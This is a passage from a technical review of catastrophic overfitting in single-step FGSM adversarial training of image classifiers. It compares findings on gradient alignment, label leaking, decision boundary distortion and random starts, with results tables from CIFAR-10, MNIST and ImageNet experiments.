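The proof uses the fact that each active unit contributes its filter to the gradient, so a perturbation can change the gradient only by switching units on or off. In the limit, alignment equals the share of active units that stay active after the random perturbation. An active unit has w·z ≥ 0, and the noise is as likely to raise this value as to lower it, so the unit stays active with probability at least one half. Alignment is therefore at least 0.5 for any ε.

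For small ε the alignment is much higher, because most units are too far from their switching point for the noise to switch them. With 27 values per patch and ε = 8/255, only about 1% of active units switch off, so the limiting alignment is about 0.99. The lemma's looser formula gives about 0.7.

The lemma does not cover deep networks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in a ResNet-18 at initialisation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a related result for random convolutional networks, using straight-line distance. With high probability, the network's output has absolute value at most a and its gradient has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3. Moving that far along the gradient therefore shifts the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign.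 The same bounds keep the cosine between the original gradient and the gradient at every point in this region above 0.94. The constants depend on the architecture, so the theorem does not establish that the region includes the corners at ε = 8/255.

FGSM therefore works well early in training because randomly initialised networks are close to linear at this scale. Neither result guarantees that they stay close to linear as the weights change, and in FGSM training the alignment can later collapse.

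### How exact the inner maximisation must be

Adversarial training can succeed without finding the exact maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues point out that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set around it. Danskin's theorem then applies to the smaller set, so a weight update computed at the local maximum still reduces the worst loss in that set. The corner FGSM picks may not even be a local maximum, and then this argument doesn't apply.

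A poor solution to the inner problem can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one weight and one input, where the inner problem is to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is 1, at x′ = 1, but the slope is zero at x′ = 0, so a gradient method that starts there stays there. The gradient with respect to the weight is also zero there, so training makes no progress against the worst case.

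Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a test for how well an attack has converged. For a perturbation δ, they compute

c(δ) = ε‖∇L(δ)‖₁ − δ·∇L(δ).

The quantity c is the largest further rise in loss within the ball under a linear approximation at δ. It is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every coordinate of δ with a nonzero gradient already equals ε times the sign of that gradient. At FGSM's corner, c equals 2ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over the coordinates whose gradient signs changed between the clean input and the corner, so checking the corner takes one extra gradient computation. In the wrong-corner example, c is 13 at FGSM's corner and 0 at the best corner, but it is also 0 at (−1, 1), where the loss is only 3.5. A value of zero therefore rules out a first-order improvement, but a better point may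 still exist elsewhere in the ball.

Wang and colleagues proved that keeping c small is enough for training to approach a stationary point of the true min-max objective, within an error proportional to the tolerance on c. They assume that the loss is strongly concave in the ball, which means it curves downwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, μ. This assumption contradicts the convexity that Mehouachi and Jabari report. The error bound also contains a factor of 1/μ, so it grows without limit as the loss approaches linearity, where FGSM becomes exact. The theorem therefore guarantees little when a single corner works best.

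Their experiments are more informative. On CIFAR-10, replacing PGD-10 with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs produced a more robust final network than training with PGD throughout. Gradually reducing the allowed c from 0.5 to 0 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.0% to 42.4% in an eight-layer network. These results fit the high alignment at initialisation. Early in training, a more exact search adds little and may even do harm.

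Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that, for one kind of classification problem, single-step adversarial training can make a network robust to every perturbation of the same size. Each input in their model is a sparse combination of hidden features plus noise, and a two-layer ReLU network learns to predict the label. With ordinary training, each unit learns a mostly correct feature mixed with small amounts of many others. These small amounts have little effect on normal inputs, which contain few features, but a small perturbation can activate all of them together. Single-step adversarial training removes them, so the units no longer respond to small changes in any direction.

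The main theorem uses the l2 norm, and a companion result covers the l-infinity norm. Both assume that the network has already had ordinary training and that the data has a sparse structure. Under these assumptions, the proof shows that training on one perturbation per image at each update can make the network robust across the entire ball, because it learns features that generalise to points it was not trained on.

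## What happens inside the ball when single-step training fails?

FGSM training on CIFAR-10 can produce a moderately robust network over ten or twenty epochs and then destroy nearly all of its robustness within one more epoch. Several groups have measured this collapse and largely agree on what the network looks like afterwards, but they disagree about what goes wrong first. The order of events matters for the coverage question because one proposed cause is that FGSM never trains on the points between the image and the corner of the ball.

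### The collapse in numbers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Testing only with FGSM, the training attack, would therefore have made the network appear twice as robust as before.

Before the collapse, FGSM solved the inner maximisation well. The average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so one corner per image gave nearly all the loss that PGD achieved. Training used only corners both before and after the collapse, so the narrow range of values per coordinate cannot by itself explain why robustness vanished when it did. The network changed, and the corners that FGSM produced were no longer harmful.

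Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same epoch. Under a rough model that treats the gradient entries as correlated normal variables, the share of coordinates where the gradient sign at the image differs from the sign elsewhere in the ball rose from about 10% to about 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell just as sharply, leaving the two almost at right angles. If PGD had moved in the same direction as FGSM and stopped earlier, the cosine would have stayed near 1.

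Alignment can also fall gradually without a collapse, so the warning sign is a sudden drop. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran FGSM training on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined slowly over the epochs, much as it does in PGD training, and no collapse followed.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues had seen part of this pattern in 2016. Their FGSM-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered at ε = 8/255. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step is so predictable that a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with an iterative attack or a single-step attack that did not use the correct label.

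However, avoiding label leaking did not make the network robust. The network that fell to 3.0% under a multi-step attack had trained on a single-step attack that does not use the correct label, and it showed no label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking when the attack had no access to the correct label. It suggests the simpler explanation that, after single-step training, a step of a certain size along the gradient direction can lower the loss.

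Tramèr and colleagues found gradient masking in one of Kurakin and colleagues' networks, meaning that the gradient at the image no longer pointed towards harmful perturbations. On 1,000 test images, a single step reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinarily trained network. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary network. The gradient was longer on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss surface could not explain the weak single-step attack. The loss was steep at the image, but its slope changed very close to it.

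Perturbations computed on a different network gave further evidence of masking. With ε = 16/256, the adversarially trained network had an error of 26.6% on single-step examples computed from its own gradient, but 36.3% on those computed from a different, ordinarily trained network. An ordinary network showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 69.6% on examples from its own gradient and 43.8% on examples from another network. Harmful perturbations therefore still existed for the adversarially trained network, but its own gradient was a poor guide to them.

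These measurements describe finished networks, but *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) followed a small network during single-step training on handwritten digits. The attack became better at raising the loss at first, then rapidly worse, so the failure developed partway through training.

### A hole between the image and the corner

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) examined a network's predictions along the straight line from an image to its FGSM corner. On a collapsed network, the prediction was often correct at the image and at the corner but wrong somewhere in between. They named this **decision boundary distortion**, where the decision boundary is the surface at which the predicted class changes.

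A made-up example shows how a hole can defeat FGSM. Let k be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, and let the correct class lead its closest rival by a score of

1 − 10k + 12k².

At the image, the lead is 1 and its slope is −10, so the linear approximation predicts a lead of −9 after the full step, at the corner. The actual lead there is 3, but between k = 0.12 and k = 0.72 the lead is negative and the network misclassifies the input. Because the loss at the corner is low, training there does little to correct these errors.

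A linear classifier cannot have such a hole. Along any line, the difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score changes at a constant rate, so if that difference is positive at two points, it is positive everywhere between them.

To measure how common holes are, Kim and colleagues define two sets of images. S_N contains the images that the network classifies correctly both at the image and at the FGSM corner. S_D contains those that it misclassifies at x + k·ε·sign(∇x L) for some k strictly between 0 and 1. The distortion is

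d = |S_D ∩ S_N| / |S_N|,

the share of images that appear robust to FGSM but have a hole. They estimated it by testing 100 points along the line for each image.

During 200 epochs of RS-FGSM training with a step of 1.25ε and ε = 8/255, distortion (d) on training images first appeared at epoch 22, the same epoch in which accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and the network became robust again. Distortion returned around epoch 71, and the network never regained its robustness. Distortion stayed at zero throughout training with PGD-2 and with TRADES, another multi-step method.

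After the final collapse, the networks correctly classified an average of 84.5% of test images when unaltered, 95.1% after an FGSM step and 0.1% under PGD-50. When Kim and colleagues applied FGSM only to images that a network already classified correctly, accuracy on the full test set was 84.4%. FGSM therefore made almost none of the correct predictions wrong and corrected about two-thirds of the wrong ones, another case of label leaking.

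Other groups have plotted similar loss surfaces. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows a hole in the surface for an FGSM-trained network and none for a network trained to have a nearly linear loss. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss over a plane containing the FGSM direction and a random direction. The loss was highly nonlinear for collapsed FGSM and RS-FGSM networks, and close to linear for a network trained with N-FGSM.

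Kim and colleagues argue that FGSM causes the distortion by always training at a fixed distance from the image. They think the step goes in the right direction but has the wrong length, and they built a training method that checks shorter steps. If they are right, the collapse is an example of the missed-interior failure.

Distortion and collapse began in the same epoch, which supports a connection but doesn't show which came first. The measure also covers only one line per image, so it can miss harmful points elsewhere in the ball even when it finds no distortion. When distortion is high, there may still be far worse points off the line. The near-zero cosine that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured suggests that PGD was finding its errors in other directions.

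The set of images that d describes also changes during the collapse. While a network is robust, it may correctly classify fewer than half of the test images after a full FGSM step. After the collapse, it correctly classifies nearly all of these perturbed images, so d includes many images it previously excluded.

### Why PGD perturbations move inwards

Wong and colleagues had made a related argument slightly earlier. They plotted a histogram of the changes PGD makes to individual coordinates and found that these changes lie further from ±ε on a collapsed network than on a robust one. They took this as evidence that the collapsed network was robust only to the perturbation values it had seen in training.

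The histogram is also compatible with other explanations, because a gradient that keeps changing sign for any reason can leave a coordinate at an intermediate value. Suppose PGD starts at the image and takes steps of ε/4, and each gradient sign is a coin toss. Each coordinate then moves randomly among nine evenly spaced values from −ε to +ε, and after many steps it is equally likely to be at any of them. Only two-ninths of the coordinates would be at −ε or +ε, regardless of how the network classified the corners.

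Kim and colleagues also saw the average perturbation from PGD-7 shrink during the collapse, and took this as a sign that a smaller perturbation was enough to fool the network. But PGD searches for a high loss without minimizing the size of the perturbation, so a small perturbation doesn't show that a larger one in the same direction would have failed.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts repeated the measurement with their Frank-Wolfe attack, which has no clipping to hold coordinates at their limits. They trained with FGSM for 30 epochs and measured the length of the perturbations on 1,000 validation images. At epoch 15, when the network was most robust, the perturbations were long. They began to shorten around epoch 23, as accuracy under PGD-10 fell, and after the full collapse most were short.

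A two-step version of the attack also detected the change, although it fooled the network on only 16% of images. Its perturbations become shorter only when gradient signs change between the two steps, so the shortening was a sign of curvature even where the attack did not fool the network. The inward shift of PGD perturbations is therefore good evidence that the loss has become strongly curved, but much weaker evidence that the harmful points lie between the image and the FGSM corner.

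### Robustness vanishes before the hole appears

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli confirmed that holes exist and then checked when they form. Their FGSM training run at ε = 8/255 collapsed at epoch 13. They took the FGSM perturbation of each test image, scaled it to various fractions of its length and measured accuracy. In epochs 12 and 13, longer perturbations reduced accuracy more. In epochs 14 and 15, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6 brightness levels, and rose as the perturbation grew longer. For the rest of training, perturbations at 20% of full length continued to reduce accuracy more than those at 60% or 100%.

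They then restarted training from epoch 12 and tested the network repeatedly over the next four epochs, each of 196 batches. They measured accuracy and estimated the distance to the decision boundary with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. DeepFool replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, moves to where that approximation places the boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. The more iterations it needs, the more curved the boundary is likely to be.

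| Batches after the restart | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Perturbations along the FGSM direction | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Network still robust | Long ones do more damage than short ones | None marked |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to 0% | Accuracy rises at every length and becomes almost equal | DeepFool needs more iterations and finds smaller perturbations |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at 0% | Short ones become the most damaging | The input gradient grows quickly |

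Between batches 140 and 392, PGD came to fool the network on every test image, even though the FGSM direction was becoming less harmful at every length tested. Plots for a single image at batches 240 and 360 show correct predictions along the whole FGSM line. A shorter FGSM step would not have helped at that stage, because the direction was wrong. This fits the wrong-corner failure better than a missed interior. The hole appeared only after the network had lost its robustness, so it cannot have caused the collapse in this run.

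The order is clear for the average over test images but less certain for individual images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli compared accuracy at a few lengths, whereas Kim and colleagues tested 100 points per image and counted every image with a hole. Some images could have had narrow holes before batch 392, but these could explain the collapse only if nearly every image had them and they fell between the tested lengths. The two groups also used different training attacks, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-level record comes from a single run.

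More recently, Pan found the same order of events in other runs. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell only after that.

Single-step training seems to fail on a few images before the whole network collapses. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) used RS-FGSM with ε = 16/255 and counted the training examples for which the attack's gradient step lowered the loss. A small number of these abnormal examples existed before the collapse, and the loss was more curved around them than around other examples. Compared with before the collapse, there were 19 times as many when it began, in epoch 9, and about 66 times as many one epoch later. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates.

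An abnormal example does not show which failure has occurred, since the loss at the end of a step can be low either because the direction is wrong or because the step has gone past a peak. By counting these examples, Lin and colleagues found that the attack was already failing on some images while overall robustness was still high. Leaving the abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so training on them seems to speed up the collapse but cannot be its only cause.

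Images with large input gradients may be especially vulnerable. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the input gradient and trained a separate network on each with RS-FGSM. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. The paper's proposed explanation, similar to Kim and colleagues', is that large steps may reduce the loss only near the edge of the ball while the loss inside it rises. The subset experiment shows which images are risky, but it does not test whether the loss inside the ball rises before the network stops being robust.

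### Collapse without a hole

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network with a single step of DeepFool. Unlike FGSM, this attack adjusts its length to each image. Let m be the correct class's lead over a rival, and let ∇m be the gradient of that lead with respect to the image. Under the linear approximation, moving every coordinate by s in the harmful direction lowers the lead by s‖∇m‖₁. The step therefore reaches the predicted decision boundary at

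s = m / ‖∇m‖₁.

The attack goes 2% further, to make sure that it crosses the boundary if the approximation is correct.

Training with this attack at ε = 8/255 collapsed too, but much more slowly. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that no hole formed. Longer perturbations did more damage than shorter ones along both the DeepFool and FGSM directions, before and after the collapse. The decision boundary moved closer to the images, but not as close as in the collapsed FGSM network.

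DeepFool's training perturbations shrank until they were too short to be useful. This can happen because DeepFool predicts a closer boundary, and takes a shorter step, when the gradient at the image becomes steeper while the correct class's lead stays the same. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed that the input gradient grew during the collapse. FGSM's perturbations have a fixed length and cannot shrink, so a network can resist them only by classifying the distant corner correctly. If the boundary has meanwhile moved close to the image, a hole of misclassified points can form between the image and that corner. The hole would then be a result of FGSM's fixed step length, not the cause of the collapse.

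A decline over about 30 epochs may not have the same cause as one that takes an epoch or two, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the shrinking perturbations themselves slow the decline. The comparison still shows that a network can lose all its robustness to PGD in single-step training without developing a hole along the direction of attack.

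## Does a network have to be trained on points between the corners?

On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on corners can be about as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed this in July 2020, six months after Wong and colleagues proposed that training needs points between the corners. Wong and colleagues based their proposal on real failures, however, and the later experiments differ in how much of it they rule out.

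### The spanning claim

In January 2020, Wong and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples "need to span the entire threat model", meaning the whole perturbation ball. FGSM and R+FGSM change each coordinate by −ε, 0 or +ε, so their training examples leave out the values in between. On this view, the network learns a decision boundary that is robust only at those three values, and a multi-step attack can succeed by using the others. Two of their experiments fit this hypothesis.

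In one experiment, on CIFAR-10, an RS-FGSM step of 2ε produced only corners, and robust accuracy was 0%. A second experiment compared R+FGSM with RS-FGSM at a step of ε on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Over ten runs at ε = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% for R+FGSM and 86.21% for RS-FGSM. RS-FGSM was also far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, compared with 36.06 for R+FGSM.

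Neither experiment changes only the range of values. A step of 2ε also makes the perturbation longer. When Wong and colleagues tried steps from 1/255 to 16/255 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy rose until the step reached 10/255 and was 0% for every step above 11/255. With a step of 12/255 and a roughly constant gradient, a quarter of the coordinates still end at intermediate values, so training failed at a step well below the size that would eliminate those values. The best step, 10/255, also leaves out the middle quarter of each coordinate's range, which a step of 8/255 covers.

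Early stopping gives another reason to doubt that a network has to be trained on points between the corners. When Wong and colleagues stopped training with the 2ε step before the collapse, the network had 40.38% robust accuracy, so corner examples had made it robust for a time.

The MNIST runs for R+FGSM also varied widely. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 34.58% means that at least one of the ten networks reached about 68%. That network had trained only on pixel changes of −ε, 0 and +ε, except where pixels were clipped at the ends of the brightness range.

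### Training on the first misclassified point

Kim and colleagues, who blamed the collapse on FGSM's fixed step length, made a related case in October 2020. Their training method looks for misclassified points closer to the image in three steps:

1. Compute a perturbation δ as in RS-FGSM, with one gradient from a random start.
2. Divide the line from the image to x + δ into c equal parts and run the network at each division point.
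3. Train on the misclassified point closest to the image, or on x + δ if the network classifies all of them correctly.

If the network already misclassifies the input at the random start, training uses the unaltered image. The extra checks need only the network's predictions, which take less computation than gradients.

Kim and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without early stopping and averaged three runs. Their method did best with c = 3.

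| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The method prevented the collapse, and distortion (the share of apparently robust images that are misclassified at some point on the FGSM line) stayed at zero. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy under the PGD-50 attack was 7.8%, compared with 10.3% for PGD-2 training and 0.0% for RS-FGSM training.

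The network misclassifies many images early in training, so the method's perturbations are small at first and grow later. Kim and colleagues tested whether this gradual increase explained the result by matching RS-FGSM's perturbation size at each epoch to the method's average. RS-FGSM still collapsed, so choosing a suitable size for each image must have mattered.

This is the best evidence that training on points between the image and the corner can help. But the method picks intermediate points that the network currently gets wrong, so the results fit equally well with the view that training needs points of high loss, wherever they lie. Separating the effect of position from the effect of high loss would require a comparison with randomly chosen points on the same line.

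Later tests were less favourable. In 2022, De Jorge and colleagues tuned the method separately for each dataset and value of ε, and it still collapsed in some settings. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that the method, unlike FGSM and RS-FGSM, can benefit from a larger ε during training, but is less robust than the paper's own method. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, its accuracy is among the highest on unaltered images and among the lowest under AutoAttack. One would expect this pattern from training on many weak perturbations.

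### Moving PGD perturbations to corners

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the spanning claim by removing intermediate values from PGD-10 training, which is known to work. For each training image, they ran PGD-10, moved every coordinate of the final perturbation to −ε or +ε, and trained the network only on the resulting corner. They used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, with five runs per method and no early stopping.

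| Training examples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM corners | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| PGD-10 perturbations | 50.48 ± 0.20% |
| PGD-10 perturbations moved to corners | 50.64 ± 0.23% |

The test attack took 50 steps from each of ten starting points on 1,000 test images. The two PGD versions differed by 0.16 points, or fewer than two images on average. That gap is well within the normal variation, since ordinary PGD-10 training scores 50.04 ± 0.79% elsewhere in the same paper.

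The corner version succeeded, which suggests that a network can be robust at intermediate values without being trained at those values. Its perturbations are also as long as FGSM's, so length alone cannot cause the collapse. The two attacks differ in which corner they pick for each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that training needs an iterative search for a corner where the loss is high enough, rather than a diverse set of examples.

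PGD still computes gradients at intermediate points while it searches. In this experiment, it starts at the image and takes steps of ε/5, so even a coordinate that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit only at the fifth step. The gradients at the intermediate points help determine the final corner. The experiment therefore shows that the network does not need to train on intermediate points, but the attack may still need to compute gradients there.

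The change to the training examples may also have been small. PGD perturbations of robust networks already lie mostly near corners, so moving them to the corners would alter relatively few coordinates. This makes the close match less surprising, but it doesn't make the spanning claim more plausible. If ordinary PGD training works with few intermediate values, a shortage of them cannot explain why FGSM training fails.

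The test covers one dataset, one network and one radius. At larger ε, the loss can curve more within the ball, and some images might have harmful points only in the interior. Moving a perturbation to a corner could then leave the harmful point out of training.

### A few values instead of a range

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested the claim within single-step training in May 2021. Their variant, Boundary-RS-FGSM, starts at a random corner and takes a step of 1.5ε, which leaves each coordinate at ±0.5ε or ±ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 42.72%, compared with 42.69% for RS-FGSM with a step of ε. Accuracy on unaltered images was also nearly equal, at 87.03% and 86.77%.

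Four values thus did as well as a continuous range. This rules out the claim that every coordinate must take values throughout the interval. It does not rule out the weaker claim that training needs some intermediate values, because 0.5ε is one.

The comparison also uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it would not reveal a later collapse. The paper is inconsistent about collapse, saying that it occurs at steps of 1.5ε and above but also that 1.5ε gives the best result without one.

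The values are restricted further when training starts from a random corner and takes a step of ε without clipping. Every coordinate then ends at 0 or ±2ε, and only 0 is within the ball's range. Over five runs, this version reached 47.65 ± 0.52%, and the unclipped version with a uniform start reached 47.56 ± 0.37%. At ε = 16/255, they reached 26.32 ± 1.42% and 25.63 ± 0.38%, respectively. These results are also from the best checkpoints, but they show that a network can become robust to changes of up to ε without training on most of the values in that range.

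Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated Wong and colleagues' MNIST experiment with the same settings and five runs. Together, the two sets of results separate the effect of a coordinate's values from the effect of the attack's starting point.

| Start of each coordinate | Step | Final values | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0, ±ε | 34.58 ± 36.06% | Wong and colleagues |
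| ±0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0, ±ε | 31.83 ± 25.36% | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
| ±ε | ε | 0, ±ε | 80.64 ± 2.22% | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
| ±0.5ε | ε | ±0.5ε, ±ε | 26.53 ± 32.48% | Wong and colleagues |
| ±ε | 1.5ε | ±0.5ε, ±ε | 85.44 ± 2.1% | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | 0.5ε | Whole range | 72.92 ± 10.40% | Wong and colleagues |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | ε | Whole range | 86.21 ± 0.75% | Wong and colleagues |

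R+FGSM and Boundary-RS-FGSM with a step of ε both leave each coordinate at 0 or ±ε, and in the same proportions if the gradient is constant in the ball. Yet average accuracy is 32% to 35% with R+FGSM and 81% with Boundary-RS-FGSM. The two methods that both leave each coordinate at ±0.5ε or ±ε differ in accuracy by almost 59 points. In both pairs, training worked far better when the attack started at a corner of the ball than when it started halfway to one. The range of final values cannot explain these gaps, so the MNIST failures are poor evidence for the spanning claim.

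Wong and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results contain another counterexample. They compared RS-FGSM with "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. Free training uses one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it carries the perturbation over to the next update. The perturbation starts at zero and changes by ε at each step, with clipping at ±ε. Its coordinates can therefore only be −ε, 0 or +ε, except for pixels at the ends of the brightness range. These are the same values that supposedly made R+FGSM fail. Free training reached 46.18% robust accuracy in their comparison, about the same as the 46.06% of RS-FGSM with its best step size.

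De Jorge and colleagues report that GAT and NuAT, two later single-step methods that add a regularisation term to the training loss, also start from two-valued noise by default. Both collapsed at larger ε, but at ε = 8/255 Pan and Yao measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 49.15% for GAT and 50.10% for NuAT, close to the 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. If Pan and Yao kept the default start, these methods do not need a continuous range of starting values at that ε either.

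### Varied perturbations that still collapse

Wong and colleagues also suggested that FGSM fails because its examples lack diversity. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this by changing how RS-FGSM uses its random noise. RS-FGSM computes the gradient at the same noisy point from which it takes its step. Their variant draws two independent noise vectors, δ₁ and δ₂. It computes the gradient at

x + (1 − t)·δ₁ + t·δ₂,

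but still takes the step from x + δ₁. When t is 0, this is RS-FGSM. As t rises to 1, the gradient comes from a point that has less and less to do with the start of the step.

Before any collapse, the perturbations were almost equally diverse for every value of t, with diversity measured as one minus the cosine between the perturbations from two runs on the same image. The attacks also raised the training loss by nearly the same amount for every t. But training with t = 0 did not collapse, and training with larger t collapsed earlier.

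Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed the test to study diversity, but it also shows whether covering a wide range of values is enough. If the gradient is constant, t does not affect the distribution of a coordinate's final values, because the randomness comes only from δ₁. The variant therefore covers as much of the range as RS-FGSM, yet it still fails. In another version, they kept the noise in the perturbation but computed the gradient at the unaltered image, and training failed again. Neither a wide range of values nor varied perturbations are sufficient.

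Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results at different radii support the same conclusion. RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε worked up to ε = 9/255 but ended with 0% robust accuracy at ε = 10/255, even though the coordinates of its perturbations, as fractions of ε, follow the same distribution at both radii.

None of these tests varies diversity alone, so they cannot rule out that it helps, but they show that a high diversity score can be a symptom of failure. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs, diversity rose to nearly 1 after the collapse, meaning that two perturbations of the same image were almost at right angles. De Jorge and colleagues saw a similar change when comparing perturbations of each test image across epochs. After FGSM and RS-FGSM training collapsed, their perturbations spread over more independent directions than those of PGD-10 or N-FGSM. Gradients that change direction from point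 to point produce perturbations that are varied but poor at raising the loss.

### Corners without a multi-step search

At small ε, corners are enough even when the attack takes only one step, a case the PGD experiment doesn't settle. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did almost as well as PGD-10 up to ε = 6/255. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's longer runs, it worked up to 5/255.

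Corners can also be enough at larger ε if training keeps the loss close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign, a penalty that raises gradient alignment, to FGSM training. The classification loss still used only corner examples, each chosen with a single gradient. At ε = 16/255 without early stopping, robust accuracy was 28.88% with the penalty and 0.00% without it, while PGD-10 training reached 33.24%.

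GradAlign does use the interior of the ball, because gradient alignment depends on the gradient at a random point there. But it never trains the network to classify that point correctly. The experiment therefore separates the need to control the shape of the loss inside the ball from the need to train on examples there, while the spanning claim combines the two.

Results on ImageNet are less consistent. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 0.1% for RS-FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, 0.08% for FGSM and 16.49% for RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that repeating their ImageNet runs with different random seeds would take too much computation. With so few runs, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of intermediate values, but the 0.1% for RS-FGSM is another case where covering the range did not prevent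 a collapse.

### How later researchers treated the claim

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) cite the PGD experiment as ruling out the idea that networks collapse because they overfit to corners. That is a fair reading for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and the single-step experiments make it more convincing. Repeating the PGD experiment at larger ε and on other datasets would show how widely this conclusion holds.

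*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* suggested a later version of this idea in June 2022, that training near the edge of the ball may let the loss rise further inside. This version does not require every coordinate to take every value, so the tests with a few discrete values do not refute it. The PGD experiment is evidence against it as a general rule, because those training examples were all at corners and the network still resisted an attack that could search the interior.

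A related hypothesis concerns the l1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates instead of the largest one. *Mind the box* (2021) reports that l1 training collapsed even with a ten-step attack, SLIDE, but not with another ten-step attack, l1-APGD. The paper suggests that l1-APGD helps because it varies how many coordinates it changes, so the training perturbations are not all similarly sparse. But it also says that l1-APGD is better at raising the loss, and comparing the two attacks does not separate these explanations.

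## Why does a random start help?

Adding a uniformly random start to FGSM raises the largest ε at which CIFAR-10 training works from 6/255 to 9/255. Wong and colleagues attributed this gain to the wider range of values that each coordinate of the perturbation takes, but networks can become robust without that wider range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Shortening does help, but it explains only part of the gain, and some single-step methods avoid collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's.

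### The length explanation

Length here means the l2 norm. For a uniform start in the ball and a step α between 0 and 2ε, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that RS-FGSM perturbations with d coordinates have a mean squared length of

E‖δ‖₂² = d · ( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 ).

The expected squared length of the perturbation is d times the mean square of a single coordinate's final value, under the usual assumption that a coordinate's starting value does not affect the sign of its gradient. The expected length is at most the square root of this, and the two are nearly equal when there are thousands of coordinates.

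For the recommended step of 1.25ε, the three terms are −0.326, 0.781 and 0.333 (times ε²), which sum to 0.789. The square root is 0.89, so the perturbation is about 89% as long as FGSM's. At ε = 8/255, that is the same length as moving every coordinate by 7.1/255.

A shorter perturbation makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. For a smooth loss, the main error in that approximation is δᵀHδ/2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Shrinking a perturbation to 89% of its length reduces this term by 21%.

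If a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and tested them at ε = 8/255. Over five runs with early stopping, robust accuracy averaged 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for RS-FGSM and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. They concluded that randomness is not important in itself.

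### Equal lengths, different outcomes

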